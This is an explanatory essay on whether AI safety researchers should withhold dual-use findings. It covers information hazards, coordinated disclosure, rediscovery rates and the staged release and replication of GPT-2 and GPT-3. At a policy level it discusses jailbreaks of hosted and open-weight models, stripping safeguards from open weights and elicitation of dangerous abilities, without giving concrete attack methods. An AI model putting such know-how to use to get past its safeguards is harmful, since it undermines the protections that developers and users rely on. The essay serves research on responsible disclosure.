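# The track record of withholding dual-use findings in AI safety research

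## What does it mean to withhold a finding, and how can the result be judged?

People who study the dangers of AI sometimes find things that would help attackers as much as defenders, and must decide whether to publish them. Some publish late, leave parts out, or show the work only to people they trust. The practice first drew wide attention in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), came with a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It released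 the model in stages, ending with the full version later that year.

### What researchers withhold

A dual-use finding helps both people who defend against a harm and people who would cause it. Withholding it means keeping back all or part of it. The usual justification is that the finding poses an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

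Bostrom classified these hazards by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such details, because a capable reader can work them out, and learning that something is possible may be enough to make someone try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Most withholding removes only the data, so a lab that announces a working attack but declines to describe it still reveals that the attack exists. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

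One common dual-use finding in AI is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. Developers need to hear about jailbreaks to fix them, but attackers can use the same report to learn which systems are weak and what works on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, offers a usable distinction between published material that only documents a weakness and material that reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

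Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a closed one, and may also use it to look for flaws in similar closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button", meaning that the developer cannot take them back after release.

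Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, software around the model or further training. People who test models for dangerous abilities have to do this well, because a weak test would miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. But an attacker could use a good elicitation method to draw out the same abilities. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats elicitation as the proper standard, so an assessor should ask what a well-resourced outsider could extract through further training, regardless of what the model does at release.

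### Five forms of withholding

- Delay: the researcher publishes everything, but later. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in steps, smaller versions first, while watching for misuse, a method known as staged release.
- Redaction: the researcher publishes the conclusion and leaves out what a reader would need to repeat the work. Some authors of papers on AI hacking agents describe the agent and keep its code and prompts to themselves.
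- Private circulation: the researcher sends the finding to a few chosen people. In May 2019 OpenAI gave the two largest versions of GPT-2 to partners in the AI and security communities.
- Managed access: people apply, and someone vets them and sets conditions. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to have the models' safeguards adjusted for defensive work, under a programme that features in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).
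- Non-publication: nobody outside gets the finding at all. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, rebuilt the full GPT-2 in 2019, planned to release it and then decided against it, as Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recounted.

Forms of withholding can be combined, and some do little on their own. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Only eight of the papers included a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Where authors withheld code or prompts, the survey found no other concrete countermeasure. Withholding them may slow an attacker down, but it gives defenders nothing to work on in the meantime.

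### Where the habit comes from

AI researchers took most of their ideas about withholding findings from computer security, where people have argued about the practice for decades. In the early years, a researcher who found a flaw in a program told the vendor privately and waited. CERT, a clearing house that opened in 1988, checked such reports, alerted the vendors and published once a fix existed. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, wrote that vendors had no reason to hurry because flaws weren't publicized until a fix existed, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers began to publish full details on public mailing lists, a practice that became known as full disclosure, and vendors began to fix the flaws.

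*It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, by Microsoft's security response manager, Culp (2001), is the best-known attack on full disclosure. Five computer worms had recently done billions of dollars of damage, and each used a flaw that someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting. Some reused the published code and file names, which is good evidence that attackers copy what they can read. Culp added that vendors had issued fixes long before the worms struck, in some cases a year earlier, but few users had installed them. He took this as proof that publicity does not get users to protect themselves. It is also a problem for withholding details only until a patch exists, because users who haven't installed the patch are still vulnerable when the details come out.

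Schneier, a security specialist, replied that Culp's argument assumes the researcher is the first to find the flaw, when attackers have sometimes known about it for months or years. Still, Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice, opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools, and thought it wrong to publish serious, hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. This last exception is the most relevant to AI, because a developer can't fix a model after releasing it.

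The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay. Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that this works only as long as vendors believe the flaw will be published. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero (2019), reports experience consistent with his argument. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Under a fixed 90-day deadline, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the reported flaws in time as of July 2025. There was no control group, but the difference from the earlier decade is large.

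The 90-day deadline is now getting shorter. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic cut its own from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both said that with AI searching for flaws, someone else is more likely to find the same one during the wait.

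AI research often lacks what computer security had, a vendor who could patch the flaw. In 2018, before GPT-2, computer scientists were already arguing about what to do without one. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish harmful findings along with a discussion of possible remedies. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all. Scharre's example was a finding that is hard to make but easy to copy.

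Biologists had been through a similar argument over bird flu. Two teams had made the H5N1 virus more transmissible between mammals, and in December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the methods. According to the government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), officials were also working on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need, which would have combined redaction with managed access. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the government develop a way to provide that access.

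Less than four months later, in March 2012, the board reversed itself, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. It had no legal power over the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford) gives two different explanations for the reversal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the teams, credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Richard Ebright, a biologist who had opposed funding the research at all, saw the reversal as a practical surrender, because much of the material was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he said. If Ebright was right, the board lost its chance to withhold the findings well before anyone voted,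 because nobody had raised the issue until the papers were nearly in print.

### Safety or self-interest?

Whoever withholds a finding often wants to protect their own interests as well as prevent harm to others, the motive assumed so far. Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge, which harms the company itself. A company may also want to protect its reputation, because a test result that makes its product look dangerous is embarrassing whether or not it would help an attacker.

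Outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart because the same act can serve all of them. A company that keeps its weights private keeps them from both criminals and competitors. Schneier thought Microsoft's motive for secrecy in 2001 was obvious, since hiding a flaw is easier than fixing it, but he also complained that security firms published flaws to promote their products. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, some suspected it of seeking publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers mostly saw a bid for media hype. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a split between those who saw a "smart precaution" and those who saw a "publicity stunt".

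Crootof, a law professor, called this the pretext problem. She proposed that researchers be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can publicly criticise weak reasons. This works when a description is enough to judge the danger, but much less well when the withheld material is itself the proof. For example, nobody else can check whether a jailbreak is as bad as its finder claims without seeing it.

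A trusted third party could examine a withheld finding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for adjudicating such claims and a four-level disclosure ladder that covers information hazards and commercial confidentiality. But independent checking seems uncommon even for published findings, which anyone can read. In a pilot sample of ten published alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its central claim, though ten papers coded by one person is thin evidence.

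An organization's later conduct gives some clue to its motive for withholding. In February 2019 OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again within six months, and it eventually released the whole model. This counts against a commercial motive for withholding it, but does not rule out publicity as a motive.

### Five questions for each case

Outcomes are easier to observe than motives. Whatever the reason for withholding, one can ask the same things of any case:

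1. What did the researchers hold back? Losing control of a set of weights is a different matter from losing a single number in a test report.
2. What did they publish? The announcement alone may give away the idea and draw attention to it.
3. How and when did the rest come out anyway? It may leak, the researchers may publish it themselves, or there may be rediscovery, meaning that someone else independently finds what they withheld. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw. Others who had found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.
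4. What did defenders do with the time? CERT's silence bought vendors years, and many of them did nothing.
5. What did the secrecy cost? In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel video encryption system and kept it back for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and, as Schneier complained, a buyer could only choose whom to believe. Crootof adds that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones.

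### Why the record is biased

The known cases of withholding are a biased sample, because if a finding is withheld and no one hears of it, there is no public record of the case. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers withhold 100 findings, of which 90 stay secret without anyone hearing of them and 10 leak. The public record would contain only the 10 leaks, so a reader would conclude that withholding always fails, even though 90 of the findings stayed secret.

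Decisions not to publish are the most likely to be missing from the record. Leahy's decision not to release his replica of GPT-2 is known only because he had told people about the replica. The findings in known cases were probably also harder than average to keep secret, since many of these cases became known through an announcement, and announcements attract imitators.

There is also an error in the other direction, because some apparent successes may be failures that nobody noticed. An attacker who finds a withheld flaw has every reason to stay silent, and Project Zero admits that it cannot know for sure whether an attacker had already found a flaw that it reported. Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

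The first problem is partly avoided for software flaws with a disclosure deadline. Project Zero eventually makes its reports public, so it can calculate how many flaws were disclosed without a patch, which was 95 out of 2,131. There is no such total for jailbreaks or test results that people withhold indefinitely, so counting leaks among the known AI cases doesn't give a failure rate. Each known case can still show how long the secret lasted and what people did in the meantime.

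## When can holding a finding back do any good?

Keeping a finding from attackers helps only if they could have used it and would not have got it some other way. Even then, defenders go without it too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) turns these considerations into a framework for judging whether publishing research will cause more misuse than it prevents. The framework covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs, so a finding can deserve publication even if publishing it would cause more misuse than it prevents.

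### What each side gains from publication

Whether withholding a finding hinders attackers depends first on whether they would work it out themselves or hear it from other attackers anyway, and then on whether they could use it. Some attackers don't read research, and some papers are useless without a lot of money and skill, though others contain everything an attack needs.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. The best argument for redaction is that leaving out the code may stop an amateur, even if it barely slows down a state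 laboratory. This protection can be temporary, because a paper published without code often prompts other people to write it.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: whether publication will bring more people to work on a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Nuclear engineering does badly on these criteria, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

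Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every lab relies on it, all of them will publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good way to set a norm, but it is less help to a researcher whose colleagues haven't agreed to one, since holding back a finding that a rival will publish next month delays its release by only a month.

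### Does the argument from software carry over to AI?

Software flaws meet nearly every condition that favors disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other people are fairly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy wouldn't last. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers were borrowing the conclusion that openness helps security without checking whether these conditions hold in AI.

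Shevlane and Dafoe thought the conditions under which publishing helps defenders often fail in AI, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and it would flag some genuine callers. Attackers can also train against a detector. When researchers built Grover, a model that generates fake news, they found that articles that slipped past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on them. The defenders are also sometimes large companies with many AI researchers, who may not need the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security on balance in a significant fraction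 of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

That seems right for the technology they had in mind, mostly programs that imitate people, but it fits jailbreaks less well. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model or the filters around it for every user at once. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, a central fix like this is the easiest to deploy. It is less clear whether such a fix removes the weakness or only blocks one way of exploiting it. With an open-weight model, even a perfect fix would not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

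So the value of holding back an AI finding depends heavily on the kind of finding. A jailbreak of a hosted model has much in common with a software flaw. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the weakness in master-key locks that Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published in 2003. He showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing it. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

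In comparing AI with software, Shevlane and Dafoe also overstated how much disclosure protects software users. A patch doesn't help users who never install it, as the worms of 2001 showed.

### How long does a secret last?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that on every day a finding is still secret, there is the same small chance that someone else will discover it. Let *r* be the average rate of rediscovery per year. Divide a wait of *t* years into *n* short intervals. The chance that nobody finds it in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, and the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

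P(still private after *t* years) = exp(−*rt*).

On average the secret lasts 1/*r* years.

Nobody has measured *r* for dual-use findings in AI, so the available base rates are for software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that one private group built between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and made public 0.87% of the flaws behind these exploits in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

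The yearly figure, which is the one people quote, is probably too low. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. Under the same assumption of a constant chance, that implies roughly 13% or 14% a year. The two estimates differ partly because they cover different sets of exploits. The lifespan estimate uses 127 exploits that had known discovery dates and were clearly either still secret or already public. The yearly figure also includes exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaw had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code.

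Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates. *Taking Stock* first reported that independent parties find 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. A revision three months later lowered this figure, because many apparent rediscoveries in Google's Chrome browser had turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing software or repeat reports from one person. The revised data cover 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the OpenSSL encryption library. More than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, so 20% a year is still a reasonable high figure for software.

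The table shows the formula's results for three rates. The last rate, for an attack that others find every three months on average, is purely illustrative.

| Rate of rediscovery | Still private after 30 days | After 90 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | over 99% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% a year | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Every three months on average (illustrative) | 72% | 37% | 2% |

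At either of the software rates, a finding withheld for 90 days will probably stay secret for that long. At the illustrative rate it probably won't, and more than a quarter of the time it won't stay secret for even 30 days.

However, the formula underestimates the chance of rediscovery over short delays. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within the first month. After three months, a second party had reported 20.2% of the Android flaws, whereas a constant chance that adds up to 21.9% over a year would have produced only about 6%. This is probably because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and people find the easy ones first. If so, a finding that has stayed secret for several months is likely to stay secret for longer than a new one. But the early peak is also partly an artefact, because people stop reporting a flaw once a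 patch is public, which leaves later rediscoveries out of the data.

There are other reasons to think the true rediscovery rates are higher. Neither dataset includes flaws that criminals or spy agencies find and keep secret. Some rediscoveries also go unrecorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, after it had sat in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Rates vary with severity, and figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, put rediscovery at 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next tier down. Some errors make the measured rates too high, though, because people seeking rewards sometimes report one flaw under several names.

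Both studies also date from 2017, before people widely used AI to search for flaws. The shorter deadlines at Project Zero and Anthropic, and Hyunwoo Kim's failed embargo, suggest that the studies' rates are too low for today's software, but don't show how much higher the current rates are.

A researcher can also raise the rediscovery rate by accident. Herr and colleagues point out that anyone who follows a well-known flaw hunter's public remarks can guess which program is worth searching, so the next discovery there isn't really independent. Announcing that a jailbreak exists while withholding the method probably has a similar effect. The formula covers only rediscovery, but secrets also get out through theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and one of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible. Adding the yearly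 rate of leaks to *r* would account for this. The leak rate presumably grows with the number of people who know the secret.

### What is a delay worth without a fix?

The benefit of withholding a finding for 90 days depends on what happens during that time. Suppose that attacks begin when the finding becomes public and continue at a steady pace until people have a defence. If a fix reaches users before publication, the delay prevents nearly all of the attacks. If there is no fix, the delay prevents 90 days of attacks, and the rest still happen later. Secrecy can also end early because others may find the same attack. If others find it every three months on average, a planned 90-day delay yields about 57 days of secrecy on average.

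Telling lock makers about Blaze's finding three months early would have changed very little, because building owners all over the world would still have had to replace physical locks, one building at a time. Early notice would also do little about a flaw in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

This argument applies only to temporary withholding, so it does not imply that researchers should publish every unfixable finding at once. If no fix is possible, the serious alternative to publishing is to keep the finding private indefinitely, and how much that achieves depends on *r*. By the formula, the secret lasts about 17 years on average if *r* is 5.7% a year, four and a half years if it is 20%, and three months for the fast-moving attack. Schneier's exception for hard-to-fix flaws in systems such as air traffic control makes sense if few people are likely to find the flaws,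 but much less sense if many are already looking.

A short delay can help in a few situations even when there is no fix. Defenders might use the time to switch off a vulnerable system, watch for the attack or warn the people most at risk. They may also be about to install a broader protection that also covers the problem. All of these require the researcher to tell somebody, so a delay does the least good when nobody outside the team knows about the finding.

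People also easily confuse a problem that has no fix yet with one that can't be fixed. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, one benefit of publication is that more people start looking for a solution. If one company can write the patch, a private report gets most of this benefit. But if the solution needs new research by many groups, secrecy may delay it. That delay is a serious possibility for a weakness common to all current AI models, and I know of no formula for weighing it.

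### Who gets to decide?

Every rediscovery adds another person who can publish the finding. Even if they are all careful and well-meaning, the finding can come out when it shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if several people can each act alone, the one with the most favourable view of the action decides for all of them, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

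In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action, such as publishing, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

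Bostrom and colleagues give a real example, the secret of how a hydrogen bomb works. Only four governments are thought to have known it until the late 1970s, and all of them kept quiet. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Their decision was enough to end the secrecy that all four governments had kept. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether publishing was a mistake.

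"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each act alone, each should become less willing to do so. One way is to hold a majority vote among them, which works well in the paper's model because a single extreme estimate can't decide the result. A vote is awkward for a secret finding, because the holders may not know who the others are and discussing the finding may spread it. A holder can instead privately set a higher bar for acting. Under one set of assumptions, each of four holders should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. This needs no communication, but the holder must guess how many others have the finding.

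Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many people who acted alone against the majority now look right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that social pressure, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. Hornbein accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but thinks that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there. The case of *The Progressive* counts against that view, because its staff were well-meaning and published the design of a weapon. Hornbein's argument is stronger for ordinary research, where a mistaken publication does limited harm.

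The same mathematics also explains how a group can end up with too much secrecy. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies it to groups in which any one member can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and is the most likely to have overestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues had already made this point and called the two situations formally equivalent. If publication would be worth +1 and four people must all approve it, at least one will wrongly say no about half the time.

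Wrongly publishing a paper is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because publication can't be undone. A withheld paper can be released a year later, though that may be a long time for defenders who needed it. Which error is more likely depends on how the decision is organised. If ten laboratories have each found the same jailbreak, and each can publish it, they will tend to publish too readily. A single company that needs approval from its researchers, lawyers, security staff and press office will tend to withhold too much, even if all of them care only about the public good.

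## Did holding back model weights work, from GPT-2 to LLaMA?

Model weights are easier to restrict than most findings, because reading about a model doesn't give anyone a copy of it. Someone who wants a copy has to train one, steal one or wait. Outsiders could download an equivalent of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. The wait was about two years for its successor, GPT-3, and about a week for Meta's LLaMA. The waits differed mostly because of how much a copy cost to train and how many people already had the original.

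### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI knew that others could copy the model, so it hoped only to limit who could do so first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss what such systems might do. It seems fair to judge the result by those modest aims.

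OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised them to the figures below.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
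| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

In May OpenAI said it chose which model sizes to release by considering how easily people could get coherent text from each one, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. It believed many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so releasing that version made little new capability available.

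### What did OpenAI and its partners learn?

Before releasing the full GPT-2 model publicly, OpenAI let four research organizations study it. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its output, the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text it generated.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first tested news articles that a person had selected from GPT-2's output, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without human selection, readers rated the articles' credibility out of 10. Articles from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, those from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed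 mistakes often explained them away because the story still seemed plausible, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment.

OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility scores between its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. But that gap also suggests that withholding the model for the final three months provided very little protection, because the August release had already given the public most of the gain in credibility.

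The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced propaganda that fitted each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers thought it could still be useful against accounts or networks that post a lot. Even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be reason to suspect that a machine was writing them.

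Judging a single text is harder. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, but most of the articles it flags could still be genuine. Suppose that 1 article in 100 is machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. It released its own anyway to help other researchers, while acknowledging that people could also use it to practise evading detection.

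OpenAI also watched for misuse and saw people discussing spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone had written code for either. It concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, though it acknowledged that criminal groups and governments could be working undetected.

Much of what OpenAI said it had learned concerned the practical difficulties of withholding. Each partner wanted its own contract, so sharing a model took long negotiations, and each new partner made leaks or theft more likely. Before the announcement, OpenAI also hadn't known whether anyone else was about to publish a similar model, and afterwards it mostly couldn't find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got.

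### Two students and $50,000

One of those attempts became public in August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced that they had trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University and posted the weights online. Gokaslan and Cohen, who led the work, were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news model described earlier, and, like OpenAI, gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at market prices, but Google donated it. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard datasets.

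Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for releasing their copy of GPT-2. One was that copying the model had been so easy that many others could do it too, so OpenAI's delay could not work. They were right that it was easy. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Yet none of them had published a full-size copy, and Connor Leahy had withheld his to encourage responsible norms. An informal norm that nobody could enforce had kept the full model scarce for six months, even though several groups could have released a copy at any time. Gokaslan's group then released theirs, partly on the grounds that others could do the same, an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe thought no lab should use.

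Their other reason was that large language models are the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them hinders detection. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding did more to slow work on countermeasures than to prevent copying. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI built its best detector from a different, smaller model that doesn't generate text. In May it had also published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, so outsiders could train detectors without the weights. But samples from the original model are less useful for detecting text from a version that someone has trained further. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76%. Outsiders couldn't run that kind of test on the full model until they had its weights.

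The Brown team had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions but never got through. At the same time, OpenAI regretted how little it knew about other people's replications of its model. A conversation might not have changed the decision to publish, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to argue for waiting.

### Needless alarm or useful rehearsal?

Many academics thought from the start that OpenAI was overreacting. Howard reported that some language researchers didn't think GPT-2 was special enough to deserve news coverage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

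Events after August support the sceptics. From then on anyone could download OpenGPT-2, so OpenAI's secrecy no longer protected the public from a model of that size. In November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. This is better evidence than the lack of misuse before August, which might have been due to the withholding. But it covers less than three months, and OpenAI could detect only the less careful attackers.

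Withholding GPT-2 could have been useful practice even if the model wasn't dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision because developers of stronger models would need the habit of considering misuse before release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had done little good in this case because the model was easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

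Holding back model weights worked for a while. Crootof recounted that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest version of Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, to match what was already public. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the attempt but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

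OpenAI probably overestimated the immediate danger of GPT-2, and withholding it prevented little identifiable harm. The delay did achieve OpenAI's modest aim. Researchers used the six months to measure threats they had only been able to guess at, but they did not develop a defence good enough to deploy. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the delay would mostly have postponed the harm.

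### GPT-3 and the price of a copy

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but, unlike with GPT-2, did not release the weights of any version. Instead it let customers use the model through an API, which connected them to the model running on OpenAI's own computers. An API allows a company to watch for misuse and cut off offenders. It also gives the company something to sell, so a commercial motive is more plausible for GPT-3 than for GPT-2.

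Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, traced how nine large language models were developed. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's release, but kept it private. The first equally good model with shared weights was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and people had to apply for access. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download.

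Money was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the computing for its final training run cost $12 million, about 240 times the value of the Brown team's computing, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million. Including experiments and failed runs raised the estimate to $49 million. Expertise was the next obstacle, while data and ideas were comparatively easy to get. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a similar model on its own in the two years after GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

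High costs deter copying only while a model's weights are private. Once they are released, a user only has to pay to run the model. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words with BLOOM, an openly downloadable model similar to GPT-3, would cost about $240 in computing. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000.

The protection also weakened with time. By Cottier's estimate, the final training run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of the figure for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved. OpenAI had also published the idea, in Bostrom's terms, even though it withheld the data. Cottier judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its imitators more than anything else, including donated computing and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the staff and the computers, but they didn't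 know how useful such a model would be until OpenAI's paper showed them.

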